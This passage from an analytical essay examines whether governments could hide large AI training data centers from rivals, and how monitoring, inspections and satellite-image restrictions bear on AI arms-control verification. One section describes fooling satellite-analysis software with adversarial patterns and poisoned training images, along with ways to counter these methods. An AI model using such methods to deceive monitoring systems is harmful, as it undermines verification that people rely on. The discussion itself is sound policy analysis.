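A government could split the work among many small data centers instead of hiding one large one. Scher and Thiergart give the example of 100,000 H100s split among 20 sites, with 5,000 at each. Each site would draw about 6 megawatts, roughly as much as 5,500 American homes and well below the threshold at which Koopmanschap and Barten expect satellites to work. Hundreds of existing data centers have more capacity than that, so a government might not have to build anything new.

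The sites would have to exchange results over long distances, which slows training and makes it more expensive. Scher and Thiergart expect a government determined to break an agreement to accept this penalty. They write that a state could easily afford the split even if it added 30% to the cost. Google has already trained its Gemini models across several data centers, although it owns the fast network connecting them and wasn't trying to hide the traffic.

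More sites also give investigators more chances to find one. If each of the 20 sites had an independent 10% chance of discovery, the probability that all would stay secret would be 0.9^20, or about 12%. If the chance per site were only 2%, the probability would be 67%. These percentages are invented, but they show that splitting up a project protects it only if each part is much harder to find than the whole. Splitting up a project also increases the number of people who could reveal it. Baker and colleagues think that whistleblower programs and records tracking every chip from the factory could work even against small clusters, which inspectors and satellites might miss.

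### In orbit

Orbit is probably the worst place to hide a data center. Other countries would see the launches, and radars and telescopes would track whatever went up. The site would also be enormous, because equipment in a vacuum can lose heat only by radiating it. A flat panel at room temperature radiates about 900 watts per square meter, counting both sides, so a 100-megawatt data center would need more than 100,000 square meters of radiators, plus solar panels. Amateur astronomers already photograph the International Space Station, which runs on about a thousandth of that power. A government might still want computers in orbit because saboteurs couldn't reach them, but it couldn't expect to keep a site that large secret.

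### Fooling the software

Analysts can't examine every satellite image closely, so they increasingly rely on software to pick out the ones worth examining. A builder could therefore try to hide a data center from the software as well as from the analysts. Jingjie He discusses threats to AI systems that analyze satellite images in *The emerging AI battlespace* (2026).

Researchers can fool image-recognition software with an adversarial pattern, which they design by repeatedly adjusting an image until the software makes a mistake. When they placed printed patterns on or near cars, software that normally recognized the cars in aerial pictures often missed them. Another method is to tamper with the software's training images so that it later fails to detect anything carrying a particular mark.

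Neither trick would be easy to use on a data center. The builder would have to guess which software a rival used, and the pattern would have to work in different weather and from different angles. A strange pattern covering a large roof might also attract a human analyst who would otherwise have ignored the building. Tampering with the training images would require access to the rival's files. The danger is greatest when nobody looks at the pictures the software rejects. Checking with a second program of a different design, or with a thermal image, would make the deception much harder.

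### False alarms

Analysts can also easily mistake an innocent building for a nuclear one, even when nobody is trying to fool them. Pabian gives the example of a round concrete foundation near Shiraz, Iran, which around 2009 looked much like an early stage of the reactor Iran was building at Arak. Iran had also told international inspectors that it planned a small research reactor in the Shiraz area. But ground photographs posted online showed that the foundation belonged to a 30-story cylindrical hotel, and older satellite pictures showed that the site had been an amusement park.

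Some mistakes were worse. A plant in northeastern Syria was suspected of being a secret uranium enrichment facility. It was identified as a cotton mill after a German journalist interviewed the chief engineer who had built it and independent researchers compared the satellite images with other evidence. In 2013 a man who described himself as a former CIA analyst found a "mystery complex" in China on Google Earth, and the media spread the story. The blogger Stefan Geens, who knew the area, identified it as a new industrial park. Pabian also recalls that a magazine published a picture of a livestock pen and claimed it was India's 1998 nuclear test site.

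In these cases, ground photographs or local knowledge could settle the matter by showing that the building had an innocent purpose. A commercial data center suspected of secretly training a forbidden model would be harder to clear, because a photograph from the street would not show what its computers were doing.

Outsiders can't easily test the suspicion that Beijing Military City, a high-security complex that China is building southwest of the capital, could conceal an enormous AI data center. Joe Webster, a senior fellow at the Atlantic Council, raises this possibility in *Beijing Military City may be top cover for a covert AGI program*. He points out that the site covers about 1,500 acres, appears to have underground construction, and has a military purpose that would justify tight security. He also says that there is no public evidence of large-scale AI computing there, but that China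 would try to hide any evidence of such a program.

This is speculation, as Webster largely acknowledges. The features he describes fit a military command center just as well, and he thinks the complex probably is one. If a successful cover-up would leave no evidence, no photograph of the surface could prove him wrong. His suggestion that a nearby lake could cool the computers and partly mask their heat also looks doubtful, because Teague and colleagues calculate that still water would warm noticeably at 150 megawatts. They think this effectively rules out lakes for a secret underwater site, and that a builder trying to avoid thermal detection would prefer rougher water. A small lake that stayed unusually warm all winter would be a reason to look more closely.

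### How long secrecy lasted in Syria and Iran

Syria and Iran both tried to hide nuclear plants from governments that were looking for them. Syria started building a reactor in the desert near the Euphrates around 2001, with help from North Korea. The design resembled the North Korean reactor at Yongbyon, so the builders added outer walls and a roof to disguise its shape. They also left out the air defenses and heavy security that might have drawn attention to the site.

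The disguise worked quite well against satellites. American analysts noticed the building but couldn't tell what it was. They became confident that it was a reactor only in 2007, after Israel obtained photographs taken inside it. Israeli planes destroyed the reactor on September 6 of that year, before it started operating. Syria then cleared away the wreckage and put another building in its place. The International Atomic Energy Agency concluded in 2011 that the destroyed building had very likely been a reactor.

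Iran built its Fordow enrichment plant in tunnels under a mountain near the city of Qom. On September 25, 2009, the leaders of the United States, France and Britain announced that they knew about it. Four days earlier, Iran had told the International Atomic Energy Agency that it was building a second enrichment plant, probably because it had learned that Fordow had been discovered. Iran claimed to have started work in 2007, but satellite pictures showed earlier construction at the site. Western intelligence agencies had apparently been watching for several years before the public learned of Fordow, which was still more than two years before the plant began enriching uranium.

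The mountain continued to protect Fordow after the plant was publicly exposed. Nearly 16 years later, on June 22, 2025, American bombers attacked it with some of the largest conventional bombs ever made. A government that buries a data center might gain similar protection. Even if its rivals soon discovered the site, they would find it harder to destroy than a campus on the surface.

Syria's reactor stayed secret for about six years. Even if a data center took 30 months to build, one hidden for six years could operate for more than three years before anyone identified it, enough time for several training runs. Fordow is less encouraging for a builder, because intelligence agencies found it while it was still under construction. Both sites were eventually discovered, and any plant that is still hidden is missing from the record, so these two cases aren't enough to establish how often concealment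 works.

A large data center would probably be harder to hide than the Syrian reactor or the Fordow enrichment plant. The reactor never ran, so it gave off no heat for a satellite to detect. Fordow had room for about 3,000 centrifuges, which need a small fraction of the electricity that a 100-megawatt data center uses. An AI developer also has to replace its equipment much more often. Teague and colleagues note that a new generation of AI chips appears every 12 to 18 months, so a secret site trying to keep up with rivals would need repeated deliveries of thousands of chips, each involving suppliers, drivers and technicians who might talk.

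## Whether reassurance can be separated from target data

A government accused of running a secret data center could invite its rival to inspect the site, but the inspectors would also see things that would help them attack it. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that this problem is the main obstacle to arms control. In their account, a state can prove that it isn't cheating by giving the other side enough access, but that access is often dangerous to give, so fear of cheating isn't enough to explain why agreements are rare.

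### Two requirements for an agreement

Coe and Vaynman model a deal between a state that might secretly arm and another that monitors it. Under their "transparency requirement", the monitor must be likely enough to detect cheating that cheating doesn't pay. Without the model's discount for future payoffs, the condition is:

(λ + τ × (1 − λ)) × S ≥ λ × G − k

- λ is the chance that secret arming succeeds in a given period.
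- τ is the chance that the monitor detects an attempt that hasn't succeeded yet.
- S is what the deal saves by avoiding an arms race or war, and so the most a cheater could lose by wrecking it.
- G is how much better off the cheater would be with the new weapons than under the punishment for cheating.
- k is the cost of arming.

The left side is the cheater's expected loss and the right side its expected gain. With invented values of λ = 0.1, S = 20, G = 100 and k = 2, the monitor has to detect at least a third of attempts. If G rises to 150, it has to detect about 61%. A government that expected superintelligence to give its owner a decisive advantage would put G very high and so demand very thorough monitoring.

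The "security requirement," by contrast, is that monitoring must not reveal so much that the monitoring state would do better by attacking than by keeping the deal. If the least monitoring that would deter cheating is more than the monitored state can safely allow, no agreement is possible. This problem doesn't arise when satellites and spies can gather enough information on their own, because a treaty that relies on them exposes nothing new.

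Coe and Vaynman argue that the conflict is worst when the forbidden activity is small, quick or similar to civilian work, and when other secrets are in the same place. Both conditions apply inside a data center. Forbidden training may look much like ordinary commercial computing, so inspectors would need a lot of access. They would also be close to the developer's models, its customers' data and the equipment that keeps the building running.

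### Inspectors in Iraq

After the 1991 Gulf War, a United Nations commission called UNSCOM had to verify that Iraq had given up its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons programs. By 1996 Iraq had suspended them, though it hoped to resume them later. It still obstructed the inspectors, almost always at sites connected with Saddam Hussein's personal safety.

Saddam Hussein's palaces were big enough to hide weapons work, so the inspectors needed to enter them, but he also lived there. The Special Security Office was responsible for both concealing the weapons programs and protecting him. The United States was also helping his domestic opponents try to overthrow him. The CIA placed people on inspection teams and reportedly used the visits to coordinate with coup plotters. In captured recordings of Saddam's meetings, officials discuss whether agreeing to the inspectors' latest request would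 endanger the regime. Senior American officials generally took Iraq's refusals as evidence that it still had weapons to hide.

In December 1998 UNSCOM withdrew its inspectors, and the United States and Britain bombed Iraq for four days. Their targets included organizations that protected Saddam. The following month, American newspapers reported that US intelligence had used UNSCOM's work to eavesdrop on his security services, and critics concluded that the inspections had helped planners choose targets. How much the inspections helped is uncertain, because the planners also had satellites and spies. Iraq did not let UN weapons inspections resume until November 2002.

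Coe and Vaynman argue that without this danger, Iraq would have had no reason to refuse even the most intrusive inspections, and the 2003 war would not have happened. The recordings support the claim about Iraq's motives fairly well, but the claim about the war is more doubtful because the Bush administration had other reasons for wanting Saddam gone.

### Battleships, aircraft and missiles

Between the world wars, the great powers agreed to limit large warships but never managed to limit aircraft or armies. Battleships took years to build, usually in the open, so spies and newspapers could count them. Aircraft were harder to limit because a factory that made airliners could switch to bombers. Verifying a limit would have required inspectors, and Britain, whose First Lord of the Admiralty spoke of the "bareness of the cupboard", feared that they would discover how little war material it had.

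A gigawatt campus, like a battleship, is slow to build and hard to miss. Its chips, like the aircraft industry, have both civilian and dangerous uses that outsiders can't easily tell apart. Rivals could therefore agree on a limit to the size of data centers with much less intrusion than a limit on what companies do inside them.

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 shows that inspections can sometimes be made safe enough. The United States at first proposed to inspect Soviet missile facilities "anytime anywhere", then realized it couldn't accept the same inspections itself. It later proposed continuous monitoring at only one production facility. A sensor there would show whether a departing missile was a banned type, without revealing the technical details of other missiles made at the plant. Negotiators knew the Soviet Union could still hide some violations, but they thought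 the sensor would catch enough of them.

Coe and Vaynman chose these cases, and it is hard to judge how dangerous inspections seemed without being influenced by whether a deal followed. Their best evidence is that officials at the time described the problem in much the same way. In 1951, for example, the CIA warned that more thorough inspections would make Soviet concealment harder but would also increase the risk of revealing American secrets.

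### Which technologies help

*Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (Vaynman, 2021) considers how new technology might change the trade-off. Vaynman expects small satellites to make agreements more likely, since governments can see more without asking permission. Admitting inspectors also gives away less once a rival can photograph a base from orbit, because the base's location is no longer secret.

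Equipment inside another country has to pass a different test, which Vaynman calls demonstrable control. The monitoring state must be able to limit what it collects and prove to its host that it has done so. A human inspector does badly on this test because the host can choose the route and confiscate the inspector's notes, but can't check what the inspector remembers. A camera with a fixed view and resolution does better. Old, familiar equipment also has an advantage, because both sides know what it can do.

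Vaynman is pessimistic about using AI to analyze what monitors collect. The monitored state might agree to release apparently harmless data, then worry that the other side's software could combine it with other sources and find a weakness. The monitor could explain how the software works, but that might reveal the monitor's own secrets. AI also makes it easier to fake pictures and design decoys. Her conclusions are predictions, and no major arms control treaty has tested them since.

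No technology can separate reassurance from target data when the same fact serves both purposes. If a treaty makes countries declare their bases so that others can check them, the declaration is also a list of targets. A declaration would reveal almost nothing new about well-known campuses such as Abilene, but a small, unnoticed site would lose its obscurity, which is its best protection.

In a 2026 book, Vaynman argues that political upheaval at home can lead rivals to sign agreements, and that rivals that expected deception choose intensive verification. The United States and China would presumably expect deception over AI, so they might not settle for light monitoring.

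### Six facts about a data center

Facts about a data center vary widely in how reassuring they are and how useful they are to an attacker. The ratings below are rough judgments about a site whose owner says it is harmless.

| Fact | Visible from outside? | Value for reassurance | Value for targeting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location | Yes | Low by itself | High, and lasts for decades |
| Size | Roughly | Medium, because it limits what the site could do | Medium, because it shows which sites matter |
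| Construction stage | Yes | High until the site opens | Medium until the site opens |
| Running or idle | Often | Low, unless the owner has promised to shut it down | Low to medium |
| Chip count | Rarely | High if there is an agreed limit | Low to medium |
| Workload | No | High | Medium, because it can single out the most important site |

The table partly supports the idea that outside observation mostly produces target data, while reassurance requires information from inside the data center. Location is the easiest fact to see and the most useful to an attacker. Knowing the workload would provide the most reassurance, but satellites can't show it.

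Construction is the main exception. A rival that sees an empty field or a half-finished hall can tell that it has some months before the chips arrive, and an attacker would find little there to destroy.

Information about what happens inside a data center can also help an attacker choose targets. Suppose a country has ten large campuses and inspectors certify that nine of them only serve customers. The certificates would make a preventive strike on those nine less likely, but they would also single out the tenth as a more likely target.

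Restricting photographs of a well-known campus would remove very little target data, because its location is already known and the building can't move. But it would deprive a worried government of much of the new evidence it needs every few months to stay reassured.

### Delays and blurred pictures

Delaying the release of images by two weeks would protect mobile air defenses much better than it would protect a data center. The delay would reduce reassurance only slightly, though, because two weeks is about 3% of an 18-month construction project. It could also stop an attacker from using public images to check the damage quickly and decide whether to strike again.

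Blurring the images is a worse option. Coarser images would still show an attacker where the site is, but everyone else would find it harder to judge the site's size without a clear view of the cooling units. Blurring would hide details of the equipment and defenses, which is a real benefit, but a government with its own satellites could see those anyway.

### Totals, neutral bodies and shared pictures

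A government could declare its country's total computing capacity without saying how much is at each site. Rivals could compare that total with their own estimate from satellite images. If their estimate was far higher, they would know the declaration was false. But they couldn't confirm that it was complete, and their estimate would be too uncertain to reveal a modest understatement.

Random inspections could make such a declaration more convincing. The government would write a list of its sites and publish only a digital fingerprint of it, a short code that would no longer match if anyone changed an entry. Inspectors would then choose entries at random for the government to reveal. If a list of 100 sites gave false figures for ten, inspectors who checked 20 would have about a 90% chance of finding at least one false entry, and the other 80 entries would stay secret. This method can't find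 a data center that is missing from the list, which would require satellites or records of chip sales.

A neutral body could collect sensitive information and report only whether each country was keeping its promises. Coe and Vaynman think this would solve the problem in principle, but both sides would have to trust the body to report violations and keep everything else secret. After UNSCOM, a government would have good reason to doubt that the body could keep spies out. The United States and China would also still have the images their own satellites collect. The body would be more useful for information from inside data centers, and to countries without good satellites, as Open Skies flights were.

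Sharing the pictures with the country they show would let it correct mistakes. If analysts had confused one type of cooling unit with another, for example, the owner could explain the error before anyone treated the site as a threat. Sharing would not remove any target data, and it might teach a cheater what its rivals could see. In 1979 American officials worried that the Soviet Union had obtained secret details of US reconnaissance satellites and could use them to hide violations of a missile treaty. This is less of a concern with commercial satellites, because their capabilities are public.

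### Checks inside the building

The most useful check would reveal what the chips were doing and very little else. The missile sensor is a good precedent because it revealed one fact about each missile. A similar system for data centers could report whether the site's work matched what its owner had declared, without revealing the model, the customers' data or a plan of the building.

The trusted computers that Baker and colleagues propose would do something like this, but much of the technology is not ready. The host would need to be sure that the equipment couldn't send out anything extra, and the monitor would need to be sure that the host hadn't tampered with it. Simple devices that both sides had examined would help. An AI system that watched everything and decided for itself what was suspicious might catch more violations, but few governments would let a rival install one.

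People would probably still have to enter the building to set up the equipment and check for hidden rooms. Their visits could follow a fixed route, with covers over equipment unrelated to the agreement. That would leave some risk, but much less than letting inspectors move freely.

### Planet's restrictions on the Middle East

Governments and companies have so far relied on withholding images. Under "shutter control", a government orders or informally asks commercial satellite companies not to take or release images of an area. American law allows such restrictions on grounds of national security or foreign policy. Washington has also used money, buying exclusive rights to one company's pictures of Afghanistan in 2001.

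The California company Planet Labs, which operates more than 200 satellites, restricted access to its images in stages after the war with Iran began on February 28, 2026. In early March it delayed new images of the Gulf states by 96 hours. This delay did not cover Iran, according to TRT World's *Leading satellite firm holds Gulf states images for 96 hours*. On March 9 the company lengthened the delay to two weeks and added all of Iran and nearby allied bases. In the Spokesman-Review's *Satellite companies restrict access to Middle East imagery amid Iran war*, the company insists that no government had required this: "It is Planet's decision."

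In early April the Trump administration asked for an "indefinite withholding of imagery", and Planet agreed. Kurdistan24's *Planet Labs Halts High-Resolution Middle East Imagery Amid Ongoing Conflict* (2026) reports that the policy applied to images taken since March 9 and would last until the conflict ended. Planet would release pictures case by case, mainly for urgent needs.

Its competitor Vantor also limited who could order new images of parts of the region or buy old ones. Vantor said it made the decision itself. It exempted journalists in its news program from delays, although it has never given news organizations pictures of American or allied forces.

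SatNews' *Breaking Orbital Silence* (2026) reported in July that Planet had restored its Middle East imagery. But Euronews' *Washington kérésére műholdképeket tartanak vissza a közel-keleti háborúról* (2026), a Hungarian article from November 30, says Planet has restricted images at Washington's request, including those of Gaza and southern Lebanon. The July restoration may have been partial, or Planet may have tightened its restrictions again.

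The House Intelligence Committee has asked the Pentagon and the director of national intelligence for a plan to regulate the whole commercial imagery industry, according to NEWSru.co.il, an Israeli news site summarizing a *New York Times* report.

### What the restrictions can achieve

Kevin O'Connell, who has led the US Office of Space Commerce, points out that China can easily supply pictures of the same places. The satellite researcher Ollie Ballinger makes a similar argument in Internazionale's *Se si spengono i satelliti* (2026). In 2021, Vaynman concluded that the remaining American limits on commercial images were almost meaningless for intelligence, because foreign companies didn't have to follow them.

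The restrictions could still make recent pictures somewhat harder to get. MizarVision reportedly bought some of its pictures from Western companies, and an armed group without a Chinese supplier might have no other source. Even a few hours' delay could save lives if it kept a recent picture of troops from an attacker. No public evidence shows that the restrictions prevented a strike, but one that was prevented would be hard to identify.

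Restrictions on satellite images do much less for data centers. Planet's restricted area covers the Gulf states, including the Stargate site in Abu Dhabi, but Iran had shown the site in a video by early April. Withholding new pictures could still hide changes in the site's air defenses or the effects of an attack. Outsiders would also find it harder to follow construction, although they could still use free European images and other companies' pictures.

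The restrictions immediately hampered journalists. CBS News' *Satellite companies curb access to Mideast imagery* (2026) reports that images from Planet had helped reporters investigate a missile strike on a girls' school in Minab, Iran, on the first day of the war. The images showed severe damage to the school and the neighboring Revolutionary Guards compound. Iran says 175 people died, and a preliminary assessment found that the United States was probably responsible. According to Internazionale, early satellite images also showed more damage to American bases than the Trump administration had admitted.

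Victoria Samson of the Secure World Foundation, a space security nonprofit, thinks the April restriction did more to limit the American public's understanding of the war than to change the battlefield. In Space.com's *'It probably will start a precedent'*, she said that people also use Planet's images to follow refugees, assess damage and study farming. She believes it was the first time a company had restricted images of such a large region.

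Free images can replace some of what researchers lost. Researchers at Oregon State University used Europe's Sentinel-1 radar satellite to estimate earthquake damage to buildings in Venezuela, and *The Economist* used the same method in Ukraine. But these coarser images would help much less with counting fans on a data center or identifying what had hit a school.

Restricting commercial satellite images would also make them less useful for monitoring treaties. A government that detects a violation with a spy satellite may be reluctant to publish the picture, because it would reveal what the satellite can see. Vaynman notes that the government could use a commercial image to persuade allies and the public instead. If Washington could have such images withheld whenever they were inconvenient, other countries would have less reason to trust the ones it allowed.

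### Secrecy about permits

Local officials in the United States often sign nondisclosure agreements with data center developers, sometimes before residents know that a company is interested in a site. These agreements usually protect negotiations over land, taxes and electricity, but residents lose the time when they could most easily object. The agreements can also delay a foreign analyst's discovery of a project, though satellites will soon reveal the construction site.

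After *The Oregonian* asked for Google's water use figures, the city of The Dalles, Oregon, treated them as a trade secret and went to court in 2021 to withhold them. It dropped the case the following year and released the figures, which showed that Google's data centers had used more than a quarter of the city's water in 2021. That information mattered a great deal to people who shared the supply and would have been of very little use to an attacker.

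Closing permit files altogether would have similar drawbacks, since reporters relied on public records to count the unpermitted gas turbines in Southaven. A foreign government could have counted the turbines by satellite, but it had no reason to inform nearby residents.

The US Federal Energy Regulatory Commission already has a narrower rule. It can withhold engineering details of the power system that would help someone plan an attack, but its definition of protected information excludes documents that simply give a facility's general location. State and local governments could treat data centers similarly, publishing a site's owner, location, total power, water use and emissions while withholding detailed plans of the site's equipment and security. Residents would know what was being built next to them, though foreign rivals would still learn roughly how big the site was.
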